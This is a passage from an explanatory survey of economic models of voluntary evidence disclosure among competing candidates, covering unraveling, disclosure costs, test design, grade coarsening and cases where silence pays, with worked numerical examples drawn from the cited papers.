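When hiding carries a penalty, more competition makes candidates reveal more. Suppose that showing is free, that 10% of candidates have no certificate, and that everyone else shows theirs, so a blank is worth 50. A candidate who hides a score of 0 wins half the time against one rival, but only 0.2% of the time in a field of ten. A penalty worth 1% of the place's value would therefore deter this candidate from hiding in the field of ten, but not against a single rival.

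Kartik and colleagues find the same pattern in a different setting. Their senders hold separate evidence about a single question, such as whether Anna or Boris would do the job better. Anna wants the selector to be as confident as possible that she would, and Boris wants the opposite. Either may have no evidence, and neither can prove that they have none. Given the true answer, Anna's evidence is independent of Boris's.

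If messages are free, Anna and Boris each use the same cutoff as they would if the other did not exist. This is less obvious than with separate scores, because Boris's evidence now bears on Anna. But whatever Boris shows, the selector ends up with a better opinion of Anna if her own message made a better impression.

When there are costs, the result rests on a theorem from Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. If two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects new evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, and expects better evidence to bring them closer still. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that she is the better candidate, and the selector, who has not seen her evidence, thinks 40%. A referee who is right three times in four is about to give a verdict. The selector will move to 67%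 if the verdict favours Anna and to 18% if it does not. Anna thinks the chance of a favourable verdict is 65%, so she expects the selector to end up at 50% on average. If the referee were right nine times in ten, she would expect the selector to end up at 65% on average.

A rival's evidence affects a candidate the same way the referee's verdict does. The table shows the weakest evidence a candidate will reveal, measured by the chance it implies that the candidate is the better one. It assumes that half of candidates have evidence, that the strength of this evidence is evenly spread from 0 to 100%, and that any cost equals ten percentage points of the selector's belief.

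| | Cutoff with no other information | Cutoff with the 75% referee |
|---|---|---|
| Showing and hiding are free | 41% | 41% |
| Showing costs 10 points | 52% | 55% |
| Hiding costs 10 points | 32% | 29% |

In the second row, a candidate with 52% does equally well by staying silent and passing for 42% or by paying the fee and ending up with 42%. Adding the referee makes silence better, because the candidate expects the verdict to raise the selector's estimate from 42% to about 44% without any fee. In the third row, a candidate with 32% also passes for 42% by hiding, but expects the referee to lower the selector's estimate to 39%, so hiding is no longer worth the penalty.

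Disclosure by one candidate discourages disclosure by the other if disclosing is costly, and encourages it if hiding is costly. This holds whether the candidates want the selector to believe the same thing or opposite things. As an example of a cost of hiding, Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

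When showing evidence carries a fee, adding a rival can leave the selector worse informed. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, each candidate has evidence 80% of the time. That evidence is conclusive 30% of the time and otherwise right 70% of the time. The fee for showing it is 36 points. If only Anna can send evidence, she shows a moderately favourable item, because that leaves her with 70 − 36 = 34 points, while silence would leave her with 31. Boris would show conclusive evidence against her if he had it, so once he joins, his silence counts in her favour. Her own silence is then worth slightly more than 34, and she keeps the item to herself. The same holds for Boris, so in equilibrium each shows only conclusive evidence. The selector's average squared error rises from 0.1864 with Anna alone to 0.19 with both, compared with 0.25 with no evidence. The harm is small, but it comes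 from consulting a second source with the opposite interest, which is the usual remedy for a biased one.

### When two candidates hold the same evidence

Anna and Boris might have copies of the same document instead of separate evidence. Suppose an assessor watched them work together and rated them on a scale from 0, which favours Boris, to 100, which favours Anna. Every rating is equally likely, and each of them has a 50% chance of holding a copy. If only Anna could have one, she would hide any rating below 41. If Boris could have one too, she would hide any rating below 50, because the selector must consider that Boris may be hiding a rating that favours her. Boris would hide any rating above 50.

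Kartik and colleagues prove that rivals with opposite interests who may hold the same evidence always disclose less than each would alone, even if disclosure is free. For some decisions, the selector would do better with either of them alone. This changes if both are certain to have the evidence, because whatever value the selector puts on silence, one of them will do better by showing the evidence and so will show it.

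Candidates disclose more when they may hold the same evidence and want the selector to believe the same thing. Suppose Anna and Boris come from the same little-known school, compete against candidates from other schools, and each have a 50% chance of holding their school's inspection report. If neither shows it, the selector has more reason to suspect that it is bad than if only one of them could have held it, because a good report would have had two chances to appear. The cutoff for showing the report therefore falls from 41 to 33.

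### Choosing the test before knowing the result

Candidates in these examples know their evidence before they decide whether to show it. If they instead commit to a test whose result they cannot hide, full disclosure can fail even when every candidate has access to a free, perfect test and the candidates' qualities are independent.

Banerjee and colleagues show this with their field of N candidates, each of whom is good with probability 1/N. Suppose there are ten candidates and nine choose a test that reveals everything. The tenth can do the same or choose a test that reveals nothing. If the tenth reveals nothing, the selector gives that candidate a 10% chance of being good, which beats the other nine if they all turn out bad.

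| The tenth candidate is | Chance of winning if the test reveals everything | Chance of winning if it reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| good (10% of the time) | 65.1% | 38.7% |
| bad (90% of the time) | 3.9% | 38.7% |
| average | 10.0% | 38.7% |

Revealing nothing almost quadruples the candidate's chances. As the field grows, the probability of winning this way approaches 1/e, or about 37%, while the chance for a candidate who reveals everything falls towards zero.

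The table also shows why a candidate who already holds the result cannot use this strategy. A good candidate would show the result and win 65% of the time rather than stay silent and win 39%, so silence would unravel. A candidate who chose an empty test in advance has no result to hide, so the selector has no reason to think worse of the silence. If this candidate is good, the empty test lowers the chance of winning by 26 points, and the candidate would like to abandon the arrangement. But the test raises the chance by 35 points if the candidate is bad, which is nine times as likely.

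Full disclosure could become weakly dominant again if the selector committed to treating every result as if it came from the worst candidate who could have obtained it. A pass would then count as a fail if any bad candidate could pass. Under that rule, no test could give a candidate an assessment above its true quality, and the fully revealing test would always give exactly that. Applying the lowest-possible rule only to blanks would not be enough, because a candidate could evade it by taking a test that reveals almost nothing. The stricter rule would be harder to keep, since a selector who sees a mostly reliable pass knows that it is evidence of quality.

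Without such a rule, universal silence isn't an equilibrium either. If nine candidates reveal nothing, the tenth can choose a test that fails 1% of candidates, all of them bad. The tenth candidate passes 99% of the time, and passing raises their rating from 10% to 10.1%, which is enough to win.

The only symmetric equilibrium lies in between. Each candidate takes a finely graded test whose result is the probability, s, that the candidate is good. With N candidates, the chance of a result of s or lower is s^(1/(N−1)). With ten candidates, half of all results are below 0.2%, and about 7% are above 50%.

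No candidate can do better by switching to another test. Each rival scores below s with probability s^(1/(N−1)), so all N − 1 rivals score below s with probability s. A result of 60%, for example, wins 60% of the time. Any test must give an average result of 1/N, so any test wins with probability 1/N.

The next table gives the probability that the selector appoints a good candidate.

| Candidates | Choosing at random | Equilibrium tests | All qualities revealed | Loss factor |
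|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 75% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% | 65.1% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1% | 50.3% | 63.4% | 1.26 |

The loss factor is the fully informed selector's result divided by the equilibrium result. In a large field it settles at about 1.26, so with competition the selector gets most of what full information would provide, even though no candidate reveals everything.

The loss is greater when good candidates are rarer. Suppose each of 100 candidates is good with probability 1 in 10,000. In equilibrium, no test result raises the probability that a candidate is good above 1%, and the selector finds a good candidate about half as often as with full information. Banerjee and colleagues use such cases to show that the loss factor can come arbitrarily close to 2. They prove that it never exceeds 4 if identical candidates compete for one place and care only about winning it.

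1. At least one of the N candidates wins with probability 1/N or less.
2. That candidate could choose a test that picks out the best 2/N of its possible qualities. The candidate would pass with probability 2/N.
3. If the best rival's result were below the average quality of this top group more than half the time, the test would win with probability above 1/2 × 2/N = 1/N. The candidate would then switch, so this cannot happen in equilibrium.
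4. The winner's result is therefore at least that average half the time or more.
5. The top 2/N of qualities average at least half as much as the top 1/N, and even a fully informed selector cannot do better on average than the top 1/N. Half of a half is a quarter.

When candidates differ in their prospects and stakes, and there are several places, the bound on the loss factor is 22.19. This guarantees only that the loss stays limited as the number of candidates grows, and the true worst case lies somewhere between 2 and 22.19. Both bounds assume that qualities are never negative. If a bad appointment can do harm, the loss factor can be arbitrarily large.

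### When more rivals lead to full disclosure

Under commitment, how much a candidate reveals depends on how her chance of winning rises with her result. If Anna's two rivals reveal scores that are evenly spread from 0 to 100, a result of s wins with probability (s/100)². A test that always gave her 50 would win 25% of the time, while one that gave her 20 or 80 with equal probability would win 34% of the time. Spreading out her results raises her chance of winning, so the most informative test is best for her, and full disclosure is an equilibrium.

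Now suppose most scores are low, with the chance of scoring below x equal to the square root of x/100. The average is 33. Against one rival who reveals everything, a candidate who reveals nothing wins 58% of the time. Against three such rivals, that candidate wins 19% of the time, compared with 25% if they reveal everything. With more rivals, a high result has a greater advantage over a middling one.

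Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, show that in general each candidate discloses more as the number of identical candidates grows, and that in the limit all disclose fully. The table gives the share of good candidates whom the equilibrium test proves to be good when each candidate is good with probability one half.

| Candidates | Good candidates proved good |
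|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The loss in Banerjee and colleagues' example doesn't disappear in this way because the probability of being good falls as the field grows, which keeps the average number of good candidates at one. Extra rivals make candidates more open if they increase the number of good candidates.

Scarce places have a similar effect. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) summarises Boleslavsky and Cotton's result that two project sponsors disclose more if the selector can approve only one project than if it can approve both. Suppose each project is good with probability 30% and the selector approves only projects that are at least 50% likely to be good. If there is room for both, each sponsor chooses a test after which a passing project is exactly 50% likely to be good. Each project passes 60% of the time, and half of the approved projects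 are good. If there is room for only one, a project that is 50% likely to be good loses to any with a higher probability. In equilibrium, each project then fails 57% of the time and is otherwise shown to be between 50% and 88% likely to be good. The approved project is good 71% of the time, so the selector is better off with room for only one.

A stronger rival also calls for a tougher test. Suppose Boris has a 30% chance of being good, and his rival, who reveals nothing, has a 40% chance. Boris needs a test that raises his chance of being good to slightly more than 40% if he passes, and he can pass such a test almost 75% of the time. If the rival's chance is 80%, passing must raise Boris's chance above 80%, and he passes less than 37.5% of the time. The seminar abstract *Competition in Information Disclosure* reports this link between the rival's strength and the test's toughness as a general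 result for two candidates who are either good or bad.

Correlation between candidates' qualities can lead them to choose either more or less revealing tests. Suppose Anna and Boris trained together, so that if one is good the other is more likely to be. Anna starts with a 60% chance of being good and Boris with 30%, and their test results, each taken alone, put both at 50%. Boris's better-than-expected result raises the selector's estimate of Anna, while Anna's worse-than-expected result lowers the estimate of Boris. The selector therefore prefers Anna, and Boris needs a more revealing test to overtake her. But correlation also makes a good result less useful to each candidate, because the other is then more likely to have one too. If their starting chances differ and the correlation is close to its maximum, the first effect is stronger and both reveal almost everything.

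It also matters that Boris can test only himself. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that when two or more senders can each reveal anything about the same facts, full revelation is always an equilibrium, since no sender can take back what another has revealed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that if the senders' interests are directly opposed, the facts are fully revealed in every equilibrium for typical preferences. This condition fits two parties to a lawsuit better than two job applicants. People may still reveal less than the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), a second sender increased the total information revealed, but not to full revelation.

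### Schools that decide what grades reveal

Schools, rather than students, usually design the tests. A school that grades thousands of students each year can choose how much its transcripts reveal, and employers learn what its grades mean. In *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010) study schools that want the best average placement for their students. In their model, employers rank students by expected ability, and each school is too small to affect the market.

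In their main example, half of the schools are average, with student abilities evenly spread from 0 to 100, and the other half are weaker, with abilities evenly spread from 0 to 50. Jobs range from 0 to 100 in desirability. If all schools reveal everything, a student with ability 50 is ahead of three quarters of all students and gets a job worth 75. Students at an average school get jobs worth 62.5 on average.

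Suppose one average school stops disclosing grades. Employers then estimate all its students at 50, and they all get jobs with a desirability of 75. Raising an employer's estimate of a student from 0 to 50 improves the student's job by 75 points, while raising it from 50 to 100 adds only 25. The school therefore gains more by raising its weakest students to the middle than it loses by lowering its best.

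Other average schools have the same incentive. In equilibrium they blur their grades until no student appears better than 75, and each extra point of expected ability is worth the same at every level. Their students then get jobs worth 66.7 on average. Because the number of good jobs is fixed, the average for students at the weaker schools falls from 37.5 to 33.3. If better students are more productive in better jobs, the blurring also loses about 14% of what sorting students by ability could achieve.

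Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove that, under a mild condition, every equilibrium of this kind reveals the same total amount of information, which they call the "balanced" amount, however students are divided among the schools. Full disclosure is balanced if the value of looking a little better never falls as expected ability rises, for example when abilities and jobs are both evenly spread.

If schools reveal more than this, employers may stop waiting for grades. A student at an average school who has no grades yet has an expected ability of 50 and could take a job worth 70 now. Waiting for full grades would lead to a job worth 62.5 on average. The employer also gains from hiring early, because if it waited it would get a student with an ability of about 47. Economists also call this shift to early hiring unraveling, and in this case it results from too much disclosure.

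Real transcripts are often vague. Ostrovsky and Schwarz report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed employers only whole letter grades, although its internal records distinguished a B+ from a B−, and that nearly 40% of American high schools did not give colleges their students' class rank. *Increasing Employment with Coarse Information* (Chakravarty, Kaplan and Lindsay, 2020) reports that Colorado's law school ranked only the top third of its students, and that Harvard's gave honours to roughly a quarter and did not rank the rest.

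For nearly 40 years, students at Stanford's business school had kept a norm of not showing employers their grades. The school let them use their grades as they wished, and it graded on a curve, which produced very accurate transcripts. By the unraveling argument, the norm should have collapsed, unless it bound students even after they knew their grades.

Chakravarty and colleagues study an agency that earns a fixed amount for each worker it places. Suppose workers' skills are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and the wage is 60. If employers know nothing about individual workers, they hire nobody, because the average worker is worth 50. If they know every worker's skill, they hire the best 40%. If the agency offers everyone above 20 as one group, the group's average is 60, so employers are just willing to hire all of them, or 80% of workers. The best workers would gain nothing by leaving the group,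 since the wage is fixed. In the laboratory, this coarse information raised employment and cut employers' profits, though by less than the theory allows.

Vague grades may also benefit selectors. In *Grading Standards and Education Quality* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015), competing schools choose both their grading and how much to invest in teaching. They choose grades that do not fully reveal ability, so employers rely more on the school's reputation for quality. This gives schools a stronger reason to invest, and Boleslavsky and Cotton find that employers can end up better off than if they had seen every graduate's ability.

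### Candidates who cannot tell how their evidence will look

An applicant may control a document, such as a personal statement, without knowing whether it will help or hurt. *Competing with Equivocal Information* (Perez-Richet, 2012) studies candidates in this position, who choose between full disclosure and none. Everyone knows each candidate's chance of being a good fit. Reading a document takes the selector a little effort and reveals whether the candidate is a good fit.

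The selector does best to read the submitted documents in order of promise, appoint the first good candidate, and consider the silent candidates only if nobody who submitted a document is good. A candidate is *strong* if the selector would rather appoint them without reading their document than leave the place empty, and *weak* otherwise. A weak candidate who submits nothing has no chance, so disclosure is a dominant strategy for weak candidates. For them, silence has the same effect as under the lowest-possible rule, even though nobody imposes that rule.

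Strong candidates may prefer to stay silent. Suppose the selector gains as much from a good appointment as they lose from a bad one, so a candidate is strong if their chance of being good is above 50% and weak if it is below. Anna's chance is 80%, Boris's is 60% and Clara's is 30%. All three submit their documents, and the selector reads Anna's first.

- If Boris submits his document, he wins if Anna is bad and he is good, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%.
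- If he withholds it, he wins if Anna and Clara are both bad, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%.

So Boris withholds. If there were a second candidate like Clara, he would win only 9.8% of the time by withholding, so he would submit his document too. With one place, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the least promising strong candidate is at least as likely to be good as the weak candidates are to all be bad. Boris's 60% chance of being good is below the 70% chance that Clara is bad, but above the 49% chance that two candidates like her are both bad.

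Perez-Richet proves that full disclosure is impossible without weak candidates. If everyone submits, the selector reads the least promising candidate's document last. The selector would reach that candidate just as often if it withheld its document, and would then accept it for certain, rather than only if the document showed it to be good. Adding strong rivals doesn't change this if candidates know how promising their rivals are, because one of them always knows it is last. If they don't know, none of them can be sure of being last, and all symmetric equilibria approach full disclosure as the field grows, with or without weak candidates.

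### Selectors who stop looking

In most of these models, the selector sees every result before choosing. Boleslavsky and Krasteva (2026), in *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, examine what happens if looking takes effort. Their model concerns firms and consumers, but it also describes employers who interview one person at a time. Some consumers examine every product without effort, while others spend effort on each one and stop when they find one that is good enough.

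If all consumers can search for free, strong competition leads to full disclosure. If they all have to pay to search, each firm reveals nothing that would make a consumer keep searching, and consumers take the first product they see. If some search for free and others pay, firms blur the information about products close to the quality at which paying consumers stop searching. Paying consumers then accept products just below that quality, but products just above it look slightly worse to those who compare everything.

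More competition doesn't remove this blurring. In a small market, a firm may win back a consumer who leaves to look elsewhere, so it can be open about its poorer matches. In a large market that consumer is unlikely to return, so firms hide every match below the stopping point. Consumers who pay to search therefore stop at the first product, and may do better with fewer firms.

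## When does silence pay even though everyone has evidence?

Candidates often stay silent because they have no certificate or face a fee, but some benefit from silence even when everyone has a free certificate and the selector knows it. The reason is then how finely the selector can respond, what it already knows, what it wants, or how it will use what candidates disclose.

### A selector who only accepts or rejects

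Suppose an employer has room for everyone and hires anybody it expects to score at least 50. Scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100. If all the candidates stay silent, the employer expects each to score 50 and hires them all. Anna, who scored 80, is hired whether or not she discloses, and Clara, who scored 30, would be rejected if she disclosed. Nobody gains by changing strategy, so universal silence is an equilibrium. If everyone disclosed, the employer would hire only the top half, who average 75.

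This violates the fifth assumption of the unraveling argument, that the selector responds to small changes in belief. If pay rose with every point, Anna would show her certificate.

The equilibrium is fragile because it requires strong candidates to take a risk for no reward. Anna and Boris are certain of a job if they show their certificates, however the employer interprets a blank, so showing is weakly dominant for them. If everyone above 50 shows their certificate, the candidates who leave a blank average 25 and the employer rejects them.

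Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a selector with a limited number of possible responses and candidates who can make any true statement about their type, however vague. They prove that an assignment of candidates to responses is an equilibrium if it passes two tests:

1. No candidate does worse than by proving its exact type.
2. The selector's response to each group is the best one for that group on average.

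All candidates in a group make the same statement, that they belong to it, and nobody outside the group can truthfully say so. If a candidate says something unexpected, the selector assumes that, of the types who could truthfully say it, the candidate is the one it would treat worst.

The employment agency that offered all workers above 20 as one group got 80% of workers hired at a pass mark of 60. Candidates can achieve the same result after learning their scores if all those above 20 say only "above 20". Titova and Zhang prove more generally that if the selector has two responses and types vary continuously, some equilibrium gives candidates as much as they could get by committing to a test in advance.

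Commitment helps candidates more when there are only a few types. Suppose, as with the two project sponsors earlier, that 30% of candidates are good and the selector accepts anyone at least 50% likely to be good. A test chosen in advance can get 60% accepted by passing all the good candidates and some bad ones. If candidates already know their type, only the good 30% get in. If a statement got some bad candidates accepted, all the bad candidates would use it, and the selector would stop believing it.

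### When the selector has a middle option

With three possible responses, a weaker candidate can end up ahead of a stronger one. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give an example about a shop that sells a product with or without an add-on, which works equally well for jobs. Suppose the employer offers a senior post to anyone it expects to score at least 75, a junior post to anyone it expects to score between 50 and 75, and nothing to the rest. Candidates value the junior post at half the senior one. The best equilibrium for candidates is:

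| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | no job |
| 25 to 31.25 | senior post |
| 31.25 to 68.75 | junior post |
| 68.75 to 100 | senior post |

Clara, who scored 30, gets a senior post, while Boris, who scored 55, gets a junior one. Clara and Anna both state truthfully that their scores are either between 25 and 31.25 or above 68.75. The average score of people who can say this is exactly 75, so the employer offers them senior posts. Boris cannot truthfully say it, and proving his 55 would still get him only a junior post.

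If the senior post is worth 1, candidates' average payoff is 0.56 in this equilibrium, compared with 0.375 if everyone discloses. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and Shishkin and colleagues prove that equilibria exist with every average payoff in between. They also show that equilibria of this kind pass the standard tests for implausible beliefs. A selector therefore cannot assume that candidates will disclose everything voluntarily just because full disclosure is an equilibrium.

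These candidates do as well as if they could commit to a test, but they would not if they valued the junior post at 0.6 of the senior one. The best test would then place people with scores up to 83 in junior posts, but anyone above 75 would prove their score and take a senior post instead. The best equilibrium would give candidates an average of 0.609, slightly less than the 0.613 they would get with commitment.

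### How an unknown rival restores unraveling

With a single post to fill, universal silence collapses, because Anna can win for certain by showing her 80.

Candidates also have reason to abandon vague statements. Suppose Anna has one rival and everyone above 50 says only "above 50". If Anna does the same, she wins whenever her rival is below 50 and half the time otherwise, which is 75% overall. If she shows her 80, she always wins, because the employer estimates that a rival who says "above 50" is a 75. Since she doesn't know how strong her rival is, every extra point can help her win.

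A rival whose score everyone knows has no such effect. If Anna's only competitor is an insider with a proven score of 60, that score acts as a pass mark, and she gains nothing extra from being rated far above it.

Candidates also gain less from proving their scores when there are many places. Suppose 1,000 candidates compete for 500 posts, and again everyone above 50 says only that. About 500 candidates will be above 50, so Anna misses out only if there are slightly more than 500 and she loses the draw. Proving her score of 80 raises her chance of a post by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 25 in the contest with one rival. Even a small inconvenience could outweigh that gain, so a large intake works more like a pass mark than a contest.

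A selector can also restore the fifth assumption by responding to smaller differences in score, for example with a salary that rises with each point. Alternatively, it can commit to the lowest-possible rule for vague statements as well as blanks. "Above 20" then counts as 20, and disclosure is weakly dominant again, even with a pass mark.

### When good news is too common to boast about

Harbaugh and To (2005) ask in *False Modesty* whether revealing good news is always wise. In their main example, an instructor decides whether to mention a PhD to students, who also form their own impression of the instructor. The same reasoning applies to a candidate who will have an interview.

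Suppose everyone with quality above 33 has a degree, which is the only proof available. Anna and Boris have one, but Clara, whose quality is 30, does not. The selector also interviews each candidate, and the percentage chance that the interview goes well equals the candidate's quality, so Anna's goes well 80% of the time. Candidates want the highest possible assessment, and they decide whether to mention the degree before they know how the interview will go.

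If nobody mentions a degree, the selector assesses a candidate at 67 after a good interview and at 33 after a bad one. Anna can then expect 60 and the weakest degree holder only 44, so the weakest holder has the most to gain by speaking up. If one candidate unexpectedly mentions a degree, the selector can reasonably infer that this is the weakest holder, whose quality is 33. Everyone with a degree expects a higher assessment than that by keeping quiet.

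| Degree holder's quality | Nobody mentions the degree | All holders mention it | Only this candidate mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (the weakest) | 44 | 61 | 33 |
| 55 (Boris) | 52 | 65 | 33 |
| 80 (Anna) | 60 | 69 | 33 |

All the degree holders would be better off if they all mentioned their degrees, and that is an equilibrium too, but none of them gains by being the only one to do so. Harbaugh and To also find an equilibrium in which holders with quality up to 88.5 mention their degrees and the very best do not, because they can rely on the interview.

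The silent equilibrium depends on what the selector infers when one candidate unexpectedly mentions a degree. If it assumed that the candidate was a typical degree holder, mentioning the degree would be worth about 67 before the interview, and everyone would do it. Harbaugh and To defend the harsher inference, that the candidate is worse than a typical holder, with a standard refinement that attributes an unexpected move to whoever would make it for the smallest reward. This argument fails without the interview, because all holders would then have the same incentive to mention their degree.

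The share of candidates who hold the degree matters more. In this example, holders can stay silent in equilibrium if the degree certifies a quality of up to 50. If it certifies more than 52, they mention it in every equilibrium, because even the weakest holder looks better than a silent candidate. A good reputation makes silence easier to sustain, because the same degree is less impressive when the selector already expects the candidate to be strong.

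Harbaugh and To tested this prediction on economics professors at California's state universities, all of whom had PhDs. They expected professors to use their titles less often in departments with doctoral programmes, where everyone takes a PhD for granted.

| Professors who used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" | No doctoral programme | Doctoral programme |
|---|---|---|
| Voicemail greetings | 33 of 120 (28%) | 5 of 130 (4%) |
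| Course syllabi | 54 of 69 (78%) | 65 of 124 (52%) |

The gap remained statistically significant when Harbaugh and To treated each university as a single observation, to allow for local custom. But the data do not show that professors feared looking weak. They may not bother with a title because it tells colleagues very little. Harbaugh and To reply that "this is Professor X" is no harder to say than the alternatives.

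This breaks the third assumption, that proof can be exact, since the degree shows only that a candidate is above a line. Silence also depends on the selector's private impression of the candidate, which none of the seven assumptions explicitly rules out. Harbaugh and To prove that sufficiently fine grades restore full disclosure as the only equilibrium. A harder standard also restores disclosure, and so does having someone else report the good news. Office staff who recorded professors' greetings used a title in 13 of 23 cases.

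### When looking better starts a price war

The fourth assumption, that every candidate wants to look as good as possible, can fail when candidates compete on price as well as quality. In *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), two firms decide whether to disclose their quality and then set prices. Some customers will pay more for quality, and others are content with anything adequate.

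Suppose two nurseries stand at opposite ends of a town, and crossing it costs a family $10. Families who care about quality will pay $8 more for a good nursery than a poor one. They live mostly near the southern nursery, which has already proved that it is good. The northern nursery is also good but has not said so. (The figures here come from putting these values into Hotz and Xiao's formulas.)

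If the northern nursery proves its quality, families see two equally good nurseries, and each charges $10. The northern one gets half the families and earns $5 per family in the town. If it stays silent, families assume its quality is average. The southern nursery can then charge its quality-conscious neighbours $13.17, which lets the northern one charge $11.83. The northern nursery attracts slightly fewer families but earns $5.60 per family in the town. Proving its quality would have made the two nurseries closer substitutes, so they would have competed harder on price.

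The result depends on where quality-conscious families live. The $5.60 figure is for a town where their share rises steadily from 0% at the northern end to 100% at the southern end. If they are spread evenly, silence earns only $4.36, so the northern nursery discloses. With these numbers, silence pays only if their share rises from about 21% or less at one end to 79% or more at the other.

Hotz and Xiao acknowledge that full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because a good nursery has to prove its quality if families take silence to mean poor quality. Fixing the price in advance removes the motive for silence. If both nurseries had to charge $10, the northern one would attract 42% of families by staying silent and 50% by disclosing. Similarly, bidders for a public contract have no reason to hide their quality if the public body sets the fee first and compares them only on quality.

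### When nobody knows what the selector likes

The fourth assumption also requires everyone to rank the types in the same order. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) considers firms that dislike risk and don't know what their audience wants.

Suppose applicants can prove how bold they are on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of managers want boldness and value an applicant at that score. The other half want caution and value an applicant at 100 minus the score. Applicants don't know which kind of manager they will face. An applicant who scores 95 is therefore worth 95 or 5 to the manager, one who scores 50 is always worth 50, and every applicant is worth 50 on average.

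If the boldest and most cautious applicants stay silent, a blank could come from either extreme, so both kinds of manager value it at about 50 on average. Suppose managers take off 5 points because they dislike not knowing, so silence is worth 45 for certain. Disclosing is a gamble, and applicants, who also dislike risk, value a gamble at its average minus a fifth of the distance from that average to either outcome. For someone at 95 or 5, disclosing is worth 50 − 9 = 41, so silence is better. For someone at 60 or 40, it is worth 48, so disclosing is better. Applicants between 25 and 75 disclose, and the others stay silent.

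Silence pays here only because applicants are uncertain and dislike risk. If they cared only about the average, they would all disclose, since disclosure would be worth 50 to everyone and silence only 45. Bond and Zeng find more generally that firms disclose less when they are more risk-averse, and more when their audience is more risk-averse. In the example, all applicants would disclose if managers took off more than 10 points for a blank.

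Luca and Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middle-ranked schools the most likely. Bond and Zeng cite this finding in *Silence is Safest*, a summary of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. It fits both their theory and Harbaugh and To's, in which the best candidates can safely keep quiet.

A manager can solve the problem by announcing which trait the job requires. If everyone knows that the job requires boldness, the boldest applicants disclose first, then the next boldest, and so on.

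### When the selector uses the evidence against the candidate

Sometimes the fourth assumption fails because a candidate who proves everything gives up their bargaining power. Ali and colleagues study a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before the seller names a price. If the buyer proves a value of 80, the seller charges 80 and the buyer gains nothing from the purchase. A job applicant who shows a new employer their current payslip may run a similar risk.

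Suppose buyers' values are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and the product costs nothing to make. A seller who knows nothing about a buyer charges 50 and sells to half of them. Buyers could instead reveal only a range that contains their value. Those who reveal a range of 50 to 100 pay 50, the seller's best price for that group. Those who reveal 25 to 50 pay 25, and so on down, so every buyer makes a purchase.

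| What buyers reveal | Seller's average revenue | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 |
| Exact value | 50 | 0 |
| A range, as above | 33.3 | 16.7 |

Both sides do better with ranges than with silence. Disclosing ranges is also an equilibrium, because a buyer with a value of 60 cannot truthfully claim a value below 50, and the seller responds to any unexpected message by charging the highest value consistent with it.

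Unraveling normally starts when someone in a silent group strictly gains by standing out. It never starts here because no buyer gains by proving an exact value. Ali and colleagues prove that almost any result that could come from a test chosen in advance can also come from voluntary disclosure. In this example, the seller can earn anything from 25 to 50, and buyers can gain anything from nothing to the rest of the total value of 50, so at most 25.

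The proof requires three things:

1. No sender ever strictly gains by revealing its type completely.
2. Every message has a worst-case type, which the receiver can assume when it sees something unexpected.
3. Types vary continuously, and the receiver's payoffs satisfy a continuity condition.

Ali and colleagues apply the result to insurance, where customers may hold genetic test results. A customer who proves their exact risk to a single insurer gets a contract that leaves them no better off than they would be without insurance. Some equilibria with partial disclosure are better for customers than a ban on disclosure, and others are worse. The case for a ban therefore depends on which equilibrium people would reach, and the theory doesn't determine that.

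A selector can remove the danger by committing to its terms before it sees the evidence. If an employer publishes a salary and keeps to it, applicants can show how much they want the job without lowering their pay.

### When candidates choose which evidence to show

The third assumption also requires the selector to have room for all the evidence. Suppose every candidate has ten referees but can send only three references. A candidate's quality is the chance that any one referee writes a favourable reference, and qualities are evenly spread from 0 to 100%. Candidates see all ten references and send the best three.

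The selector knows this and must discount the references it sees. If it had picked three referees at random and all were favourable, it would estimate the candidate's quality at 80. But any candidate with at least three favourable references out of ten can show three, and 73% of candidates have that many.

| Favourable references among the three | Selector picks three at random | Candidate picks the best three of ten |
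|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 17 |
| 0 | 20 | 8 |

A perfect set of references is weaker evidence than it seems, and an imperfect set is far weaker. A candidate who sends only two favourable references has shown that none of the other eight would help. A selector who took the references at face value would rate the average candidate at 69 instead of 50.

The discount depends on the number of potential referees. With a hundred, three favourable references would be worth only 51, because almost every candidate could find three. The selector cannot work out the right discount without knowing how many references each candidate has, and in that case the first assumption fails as well.

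Selected evidence can be at least as informative as random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that whether it is depends on how luck affects the results. Suppose half of candidates are strong and half are weak, and strong candidates score one standard deviation higher on average. The selector sees one result and must decide whether a strong or a weak candidate produced it.

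| Kind of luck | Correct with one random result | Correct with the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 69% | 81% |
| Exponential (usually a little, occasionally a lot) | 82% | 69% |

When luck is normally distributed, extreme results are rare, so the best of ten attempts falls in a narrow range and the difference between strong and weak candidates stands out. When luck is exponentially distributed, the best of ten varies more than a single attempt. Weak candidates also have a lower minimum result than strong ones, so a result below the strong candidates' minimum proves that a candidate is weak. A weak candidate's single attempt falls below that minimum 63% of the time, but their best of ten does so only 1% of the time.

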